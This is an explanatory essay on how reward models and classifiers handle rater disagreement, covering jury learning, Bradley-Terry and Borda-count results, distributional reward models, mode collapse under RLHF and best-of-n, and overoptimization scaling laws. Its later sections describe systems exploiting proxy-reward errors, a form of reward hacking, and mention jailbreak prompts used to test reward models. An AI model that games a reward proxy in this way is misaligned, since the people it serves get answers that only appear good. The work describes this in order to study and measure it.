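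The method first uses BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, to turn a comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar comments. It then uses a recommender network, the kind of program that predicts which films a viewer will like. A film service can use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but a new comment has no ratings, so the network has to rely on the comment's text.

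The network combines an embedding of the comment with embeddings of the rater and the rater's groups. The group embeddings let it learn from everyone with a given characteristic, while the rater embedding captures how that person differs from their groups. The network then predicts the toxicity score each rater would give each comment. Gordon and colleagues first trained the language model and the recommender together, then froze the language model and continued training the rest.

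Most raters had labelled only about 20 comments, so a rater may have labelled none on the same subject as a new comment. The network then has to use information from similar people. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it may rely on this information too heavily and miss an individual's unusual views. If most people who resemble Dora thought the man was right to refuse the loan, the network might predict that she would agree, even if she disagreed.

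To check this, they tested the network on 5,000 comments left out of its training and measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the scale from 0 to 4. A standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone had an error of 0.90. A version of their network with group information but no rater embeddings reduced the error to 0.81, and the full network reduced it to 0.61. Group information therefore produced less than a third of the improvement.

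The full network's error also varied less across groups. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the full network's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. These group averages don't show whether the network was less accurate for raters who disagreed with most of their own group.

### A jury with twelve seats

Suppose someone posts a comment mocking prayer. A forum's moderators give six seats to raters who consider religion important and six to raters who don't. The program draws six people at random from each group and predicts their scores. The religious jurors average 1.6 and the others 0.2, so the jury's mean is

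(6 × 1.6 + 6 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.9.

This is below 1, so the jury's verdict is "not toxic". But other people could have filled the same seats, so the program draws more juries. Gordon and colleagues used 100 in their evaluation, but suppose we draw five, with means of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.5. The program takes the median, 0.9, so the final verdict is "not toxic". The average, 1.2, would have reversed the verdict because of one unusual jury. The program also reports that two of the five juries would have called the comment toxic.

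The result depends on both the moderators' choice of jurors and the rule for combining ratings within each jury. Gordon and colleagues use the mean for scores and a majority vote for yes-or-no labels. If four jurors give a comment 3.5 and eight give it 0, the mean is about 1.17, so the verdict is "toxic". A majority vote of the same twelve people would be eight to four for "not toxic". The results differ because only the mean takes into account how strongly each juror objects.

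A *counterfactual jury* is the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict. If *p*ₖ is the number of seats that group *k* has now and *p*ₖ* is the number it would have in the new jury, the program looks for the jury that minimizes

Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ*)²,

while keeping twelve seats and changing the verdict. For the comment about prayer, the program needs to move only one seat. Seven religious jurors and five others would have a mean of (7 × 1.6 + 5 × 0.2) / 12, or about 1.02, so the comment would become toxic.

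The moderators would learn that this decision depends on a single seat. If both groups' averages had been well below 1, no mix of the two groups would have changed the verdict. But the scores are predictions, and a small error in them could also reverse a verdict this close.

### What happened when moderators chose juries

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to fill a jury's twelve seats by race, gender and political affiliation. They analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misunderstood one of the options. The original raters were 74% White. Compared with those raters, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments targeted.

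For the people on these juries, the standard model had an average error of 1.05, compared with 0.62 for jury learning. Jury learning also changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed. Pairs of ratings differed 46.4% of the time for those comments and 37.2% of the time for the rest.

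The moderators' choices may not have caused all of these changes. Both the jury and the model differed in the comparison, and the new model was more accurate even when the mix of raters stayed the same. On 550 comments with ten ratings each, jury learning predicted the average rating with an error of 0.27, while the standard model's error was 0.41. To isolate the effect of the choices, researchers would have to compare the moderators' juries with one that had the dataset's original mix of raters, using the jury learning model for both.

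The changes show that a noticeable share of decisions can change when developers replace a standard classifier with a model of chosen jurors, but not that the new verdicts were better. Predicting how those jurors would decide can't settle the moral question of whether they should be the ones deciding.

### What a seat represents

The moderators filled seats by demographic group, but demographics explained little of the difference between raters in DICES. A moderator who gives six seats to women may hope to include a certain view of harassment, but the six women the program draws may not share it. Redrawing the jury many times shows how much the result depends on who is chosen, and the interface shows each juror's position within their group.

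The method lets developers choose individual raters instead, and Gordon and colleagues suggest that future work could find groups from the ratings themselves. Scarce data would still limit the options. The dataset had too few people with the required combination of characteristics for about 4% of the seats that moderators requested, so those seats were left out.

The jurors also never talk to each other. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only voting and juror selection from real juries, not deliberation. Their program predicts twelve separate first reactions, not whether Dora would persuade Chen or whether someone would point out to Emil the sentence he had missed.

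Some newer work uses language models as jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tests how such jurors respond to emotional statements by defendants in criminal cases, but without group discussion. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several language models discuss a case, with another model as moderator. Changing only the moderator shifted the jury's score by up to 3.7 points. Those jurors are not models of particular people, so the result doesn't show how Dora and Chen would influence each other. It does suggest that adding a discussion would give developers another choice that affects the verdict.

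Whoever picks the jury has considerable power. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could leave out the people a decision affects, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. A company might also blame the jury for an unpopular decision, though it chose the jury. In American courts, both sides can argue over who serves, whereas jury learning lets one person fill every seat. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the public try other juries. People could then see and challenge the choice, but they wouldn't have the authority to change it.

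### Judging comments and optimizing against jurors

The 2022 evaluation tested how well jury learning classifies existing comments written by people, who weren't trying to score well with simulated jurors. A chatbot trained to get high scores from those jurors could learn to produce text unlike anything in the test, so the average error might not stay near 0.62.

Taking the median across juries would offer limited protection against prediction errors. Gordon and colleagues note that it works when the model is wrong about a few jurors, but less well when an error affects most of them. All the simulated jurors rely on the same language model to process the text, so if it misreads an insult as a compliment, all twelve predicted scores may be too low. Drawing another hundred juries would repeat the mistake.

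## What does a single reward model learn from raters who disagree?

A single reward model learns roughly how often raters prefer an answer to the alternatives in its training data. It doesn't learn whether the people who chose differently held another view, had no firm view or made a mistake. When developers then train an assistant to score as highly as possible, a slightly higher score for one answer can make the assistant give that answer almost every time.

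### From a 60–40 split to a score

Suppose raters compare two answers to the man who refused his sister a loan. Answer A tells him his refusal was reasonable, and answer B tells him to help her in some other way. Sixty percent of raters prefer A.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores, *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share *p* of raters chose A, the best fit is the difference at which the formula gives *p*:

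*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

For a 60–40 split, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Three different populations would produce this gap. In the first, 60 of every 100 people always choose A and 40 always choose B. In the second, everyone is unsure and chooses A 60% of the time. In the third, everyone firmly prefers A but clicks the wrong button 40% of the time.

The gap also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If all raters consistently preferred A, but only slightly, the formula would give an infinite gap, though in practice developers limit how far training can push the scores. A population that splits 60–40 over something it cares about deeply produces a gap of only 0.41.

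Many developers keep only the majority's choice for training, so the reward model receives the same label for a 60–40 pair as for a unanimous one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models trained on the actual split among raters produced smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels.

Even exact shares for every pair of answers would not reveal who holds which views. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a dataset drops the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same shares. Suppose half of one panel ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while half of a second panel ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 on both panels, but the compromise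 that nobody ranks last is B on the first panel and A on the second.

### A third answer can change the winner

Suppose the loan data also include an answer C, which tells the man to lend his sister the money. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want the sister to get help but doubt that another loan is wise, so they rank the answers B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
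|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to answer C. Ranking answers by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, so it would score B highest.

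This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score. If we set A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores here are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A. Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 higher than B.

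C determines which answer wins even though nobody ranks it first. The number of comparisons that involve C also matters, because the theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of A with B, and equal numbers of A with C and B with C. B then wins only if those last two pairs have more than 50 comparisons each. Developers can therefore change the winner, probably without intending to, by choosing which drafts to show raters.

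There is a reasonable case for B winning, as well as for A, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. But choosing between a head-to-head majority and the Borda count means choosing how to combine people's judgments, and developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model make that choice whether or not they realize it.

The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this incentive from earlier work on the Borda count. Such a strategic vote differs from both a mistake and a sincere difference of values, and a rater could repeat it in every retest.

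The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Real reward models infer scores from the text, and raters usually compare only a few answers to each question, so actual scores may not follow the Borda count exactly.

### Comparisons don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college to illustrate another problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the grant, but training on comparisons teaches the assistant to mention it less.

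Suppose 80% of users each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, each gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out. If the low-income students gained only two points each, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always determine from comparisons alone, however many it has, which answer has the higher average benefit.

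Asking people for numerical ratings would help, because a standard regression on enough accurate ratings approaches the average benefit. But averaging gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It also assumes that a ten from one rater means the same as a ten from another.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes who the rater is, which instructions they followed and random lapses of attention. Dora's belief about family duty and Emil's careless reading are both hidden context.

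Their proposed remedy, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean, *μ*, and a standard deviation, *σ*, and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step.

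They first tested the method on artificial data with known true values. Each option was a number *a* between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued the option at *a*. From 0.8 upwards, its value was either 2*a* or zero, with equal probability, so the average was still *a*. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 level with one at 0.4, so it scored the divisive options far too low for their average value. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide range of scores for the options above 0.8.

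The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which instruction a rater followed. To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated *r*², the share of the predicted variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context.

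| Training data | *r*², mean and standard deviation | *r*², fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both versions, *r*² was lowest for the mixed data, so the method detected the conflict without labels for the two instructions. The figures are comparable only within a column, because 0.53 is the value for mixed data in one and for a single instruction in the other. The researchers also created the conflict by assigning two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find differences in raters' values.

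The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick an assistant into producing harmful content. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs. One trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. An ordinary reward model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1%.

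The distributional models did slightly worse than this when comparing answers by their mean scores, but better when using a pessimistic score, which an answer was predicted to exceed 99% of the time. The pessimistic score reduced the rate to 20.3% for the first version and 13.4% for the second, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Pessimism makes sense when a wide range means an answer may be dangerous. In a moral dispute, it favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, regardless of how much their supporters like them. An assistant trained this way might avoid telling the man anything definite about the loan.

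The predicted ranges are also hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't determine their scale, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. A gap of 0.36 between the means with standard deviations of 1 predicts a 60–40 split, and so does a gap of 3.6 with standard deviations of 10. The *r*² measure avoids this particular problem because both kinds of variation grow by the same factor.

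Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 31% place it above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares for another answer are 55% and 45%, its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 4, so people disagree about it much more.

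In the experiments, however, the extra labels were based on scores from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they contained no human disagreement. When trained on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, the new models reached 78% to 82% accuracy on the RewardBench test, compared with 72% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a second test, PPE-P, the ordinary model scored 59.3%, slightly better than at least one of the new models, which scored 58.2%. Accuracy on these tests doesn't show whether a model can tell which answers divide people.

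### Do reward models recognize divided preferences?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Diverging Preferences*. They used about 10,000 pairs of answers from MultiPref, with four raters each, and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater either saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

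The researchers examined samples of these pairs to find out why. The most common cause was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the divided pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Unclear requests accounted for 20% and 22%. For example, when someone asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line. Some disagreements were closer to ethics, such as whether a chatbot should explain "acceptable" ways to physically discipline a pet.

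Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than raters' errors. This is plausible for disagreements about length and format, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. In 14% and 24% of the divided pairs, one source of disagreement was an error in an answer, which some raters may have missed.

A good reward model should score two answers far apart when raters agree on which is better, and close together when raters are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on combined ratings to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores. On average, its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most saw a tie.

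The researchers also measured how well each model could pick out pairs that strongly divided raters, using ROC AUC, as Gordon and colleagues did. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation, trained as in Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.549 | 0.573 |
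| Mean and standard deviation, trained on strength of preference | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of five-point scores | – | 0.648 |

Both Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even the one trained on every rater's label. This is probably because a model that gives each answer a single score can show that raters are divided only through a small gap between scores, which is also the correct prediction when everyone considers two answers equally good. The models gave smaller gaps to pairs that raters agreed were tied than to pairs where they agreed on a preference, so the test may have counted many ties as divided pairs.

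Zhang and colleagues did better by distinguishing slight from strong preferences and including ties in the training, but their best model, at 0.648, was still far from reliable. Given a random divided pair and a random other pair, it would rank the divided one as more divisive only about 65% of the time. These models were small by current standards. Larger ones may do better, although two much larger reward models from 2024, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

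*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on combined preferences cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. This is too strong as a general claim, because a Bradley–Terry model that perfectly fitted every rater's label would give two responses equal rewards if raters were evenly split and very different rewards if they were unanimous. The claim is fair for majority labels, though, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that keeping every label doesn't solve the problem in practice.

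Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this problem either. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also used their best model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark judged by a language model. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge ranked the complying answer higher in all 21.

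### How optimization removes a minority answer

Suppose the reward model is exact and scores A 0.41 higher than B because 60% of people prefer A. Developers could still end up with an assistant that almost never gives B.

In reinforcement learning, they usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original system. The penalty is the KL distance multiplied by a weight, *β*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show what follows from the known solution to this problem. For two answers, the odds of giving A over B are

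(original odds of A over B) × e^(*d*/*β*).

If the original system gives A and B equally often, the original odds are 1 to 1. With *β* = 1, the new odds are e^0.41, or about 1.5 to 1, so the assistant gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With *β* = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives A 98% of the time.

| Weight of the KL penalty | A's share if 60% prefer A | A's share if 51% prefer A |
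|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

Best-of-*n* has a similar effect. If half of the system's drafts give answer A, a program that keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts will return A about 94% of the time, because it returns B only when all four drafts give B. With sixteen drafts, B almost disappears. This process does not exploit an error in the reward model, which is what researchers usually look for when they study overoptimization.

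A penalty weight of 1 preserves the split only if the original system gave both answers equally often. If it gave A 10% of the time, the optimized assistant would give A 14% of the time at a weight of 1 and 87% at a weight of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues tested how uneven real systems are by generating pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, an open language model. It often assigned one answer a vastly higher probability than the other. They suggest that length may be the reason, since each additional word lowers the probability of that exact answer.

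Researchers disagree about why the trained system favors one answer. Xiao and colleagues emphasize the original system, whose tendencies the KL penalty carries over. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards one answer comes from maximizing average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. The formula allows both explanations. The reward term removes the minority answer when the original odds are even and the weight is low, while the original system causes the distortion when its odds are uneven and the weight is 1.

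Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that in theory the assistant gives each answer with probability proportional to e^*r*. For A and B, that would restore the 60–40 split. The simplest version made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce largely meaningless text. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the original system. It reduced the measured mismatch between the assistant and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

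An assistant that matched the split would also reproduce votes cast by mistake. If a quarter of the votes for B were slips like Emil's, the assistant would give B 40% of the time when only 30% of people sincerely prefer it. The man who asks about the loan would still get only one answer, chosen by chance.

### When raters accept more than one answer

*Hidden Consensus* tries to measure how many good answers are lost when developers keep only the most popular one. Twenty people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 questions based on local online debates about subjects such as language, religion and work. Each question had three answers from different language models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the three answers, including none.

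For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three raters. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the person's career. Keeping only the winning answer would discard the second one. The study presents the 79% figure as evidence that several interpretations can be valid at once.

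But participants accepted answers generously, which makes a high figure likely whatever their reasons. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose every judgment were an independent coin toss with a 65% chance of "acceptable". The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer would be

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72,

and the chance that at least two of the three answers pass this test would be

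3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.81.

With the unrounded acceptance rate, the result is 80.5%, slightly more than the study observed. A stricter test also finds little difference. More than one answer had unanimous support for 21.5% of the questions, compared with 18.3% expected from the coin tosses, a difference of about three questions.

The study also reports that answer A seemed dominant when each question could have only one winner, with 57 wins to B's 36 and C's 14, although participants accepted all three about equally often. Ties may explain A's lead, because 44 of the questions had no single top answer. The paper says only that the choice between tied answers is arbitrary or depends on the implementation. If ties went to the first answer listed, the coin tosses would give A about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19.

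These calculations show that the 79% figure could reflect either shared interpretations or generous but unrelated judgments. They don't show that participants judged at random. Participants gave written reasons, and a population with real and varied convictions could produce the same totals. The answers they judged were also often less distinct than intended. The researchers had asked the language models for one answer that agreed with the user, one that disagreed and one that weighed both sides, but on sensitive topics the models sometimes gave similar, cautious answers, so someone who accepted all three may have had only one view.

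The study's most useful result, which doesn't depend on the 79%, is that participants accepted more than one answer to the same question in 225 of 321 cases (70%). If they had been forced to choose a favourite, the data would have contained one winner and two losers each time, with no sign that a losing answer was acceptable. A rater who picks A over B may therefore also find B acceptable, and a reward model trained only on such choices can't learn this.

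## How is overoptimization measured when a gold reward exists?

Researchers with a gold reward can use it to label training data for a reward model, optimize a system against that reward model, and then score the system's answers with the gold reward. In most of these experiments the gold reward is also a model, so the results may not match what people want.

### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human raters. The model came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions.

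The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model. They set the original language model's average gold score to zero, so a negative score means an answer is worse than that average.

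One of the questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As the number of drafts grew, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers:

| Drafts | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

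Between 10 and 100 drafts, the proxy score rose sharply while the gold score fell below zero. With 30,000 drafts, the gold score recovered, and the gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge", the riddle's usual answer. The experiment therefore counts "pothole" as an improvement, though most people would call that a mistake by the gold model.

### The two curves

Single questions give erratic results like these, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues describe them using *d*, the square root of KL distance. For best-of-*n*, KL distance is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing among 1,000 drafts gives a KL distance of 5.9 and a *d* of 2.4. The gold reward is then

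*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

for reinforcement learning. The first coefficient, *α*, sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain.

Suppose *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2. Under best-of-*n*, the gain is 0.8 at *d* = 1, peaks at 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at *d* = 4, and reaches zero at *d* = 5. Beyond that, the system is worse than it was before optimization. The peak corresponds to about 1,400 drafts per question, but reaching zero would take about 200 billion, so with these coefficients best-of-*n* would in practice lose only part of its gain.

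With the same coefficients, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at a *d* of about 55 and returns to zero at about 148. Gao and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for each method, so these figures only illustrate the curve's shape. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-*n*, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. They therefore advise against using KL distance to compare how strongly two methods have optimized. A system can also change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, which adds KL distance without optimization.

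The researchers found both formulas empirically, by trying different shapes. They tested the best-of-*n* formula more strictly, choosing it using data from up to 1,000 drafts and then finding that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the gold reward declined more slowly. More training data generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

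### When noise is the only problem

A proxy can be wrong without causing a fall. Suppose its score for each answer is the gold reward plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score *s* is

*s* × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. Half of every apparent gain is luck, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls.

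Since the measured gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise contributed to the fall. They mainly suspect the second explanation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) identifies which kinds of noise could by themselves make the true reward fall under best-of-*n*, assuming that this reward has upper and lower limits.

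| Error in the proxy's scores | True reward as the number of drafts grows |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Keeps rising towards the upper limit |
| Laplace distribution, where large errors are more common | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed distribution, where huge errors are much more common | Eventually returns to the average of a random draft |
| Normal distribution, with the largest errors on bad answers | Can end below the average of a random draft |

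With heavy-tailed noise, the highest score among thousands of drafts probably comes from a huge error unrelated to the answer's quality, so picking that draft is little better than picking one at random.

The last case is worse because the errors favour bad answers. Suppose half the answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. About 2% of bad answers will score above 4, compared with about one in a billion good answers. If a program picks the highest-scoring of a few hundred answers, it will almost certainly pick a bad one.

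Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with this kind of noise, the true reward fell even though the proxy's ranking accuracy was 0.828. Accuracy tests average over all answers, but best-of-64 picks an answer from the proxy's top 1% almost half the time.

Gui and colleagues also tested reward models on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. Falls were rare in these public collections of answers, and all occurred in code generation. The researchers didn't need a gold model because a program could check whether each answer was correct, which isn't possible for the question of whether the man should have lent his sister money.

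The noise in these calculations is error in an answer's score, which is different from a rater's mistake. When Emil misreads the story, he adds one wrong label to the training data. If other raters' mistakes are independent of his, enough labels can average them out before they affect the scores much. More labels from the same population won't average out Dora's view of family duty, because the people who share it will keep choosing the same answer.

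### Labels without disagreement

The gold model in the 2022 experiment always marked the answer it scored higher as preferred, whether that answer led by a hundredth of a point or by three points. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing the labels at random, but dropped this because the results were noisier.

The labels therefore contained no rater errors or disagreement, so the experiment couldn't show how disagreement affects the curves. If raters were divided, the gold reward might peak earlier, peak lower or follow a different curve. Consistent labels made sense for studying the effects of model size and data, which random labels would have obscured. But as a result, the fitted values of *α* and *β* describe the case where all raters agree.

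Fitting the gold model to human judgments had already reduced any disagreement among the raters to one score per answer. Gao and colleagues don't describe who the raters were. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between what labels reward and what people actually want. For example, raters may choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended.

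### GPT-4 as the gold standard

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods that use the comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The best known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their gold standard was the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to ones written by people.

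This win rate first rose and then fell as KL distance increased. When the researchers allowed a large KL distance, the models usually did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the 2024 results well, but so did a quadratic in *d*, the form they had used for best-of-*n*, so the results don't show which formula is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

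Rafailov and colleagues also give an example with conflicting labels. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. If the original system gives A and B equally often, DPO's training objective requires only that the new system do the same. A system that gives each half the time meets this requirement, but so does one that nearly always gives C and splits the rest equally between A and B. C could be a terrible answer, and the labels would not show it.

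This problem can also occur without disagreement. In a small simulation with a single comparison, DPO and two similar methods shifted probability to options that were not in the data. The example with two raters shows that conflicting labels can leave a system free to move towards unrated answers, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real training.

Using GPT-4 as the gold standard doesn't restore the missing disagreement. A 60% win rate means that GPT-4 preferred 60% of the summaries, not that 60% of people would prefer each one. Zhang and colleagues' results on MultiPref also suggest caution, because a language model judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed.

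### The 2026 scaling law and its noisy labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much optimization a given amount of data can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL distance that developers allow, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

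√min(ln *M*, *K*).

More optimization helps until *K* reaches ln *M*. Beyond that point, the data provide no more information, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Developers should therefore let *K* grow only about as fast as ln *M*, which grows very slowly. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √ln *M* only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. To test the law on real models, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They then used best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 drafts on 128 new prompts, and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing drafts. The gold scores for the four prompts they examined were not quite normally distributed, but the predicted curve still fitted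 the peak gains well.

Unlike the 2022 experiment, this one included noisy labels. For each pair, the researchers applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the two gold scores to calculate the probability of preferring each answer. They then drew one label at random using these probabilities and kept it throughout training. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones.

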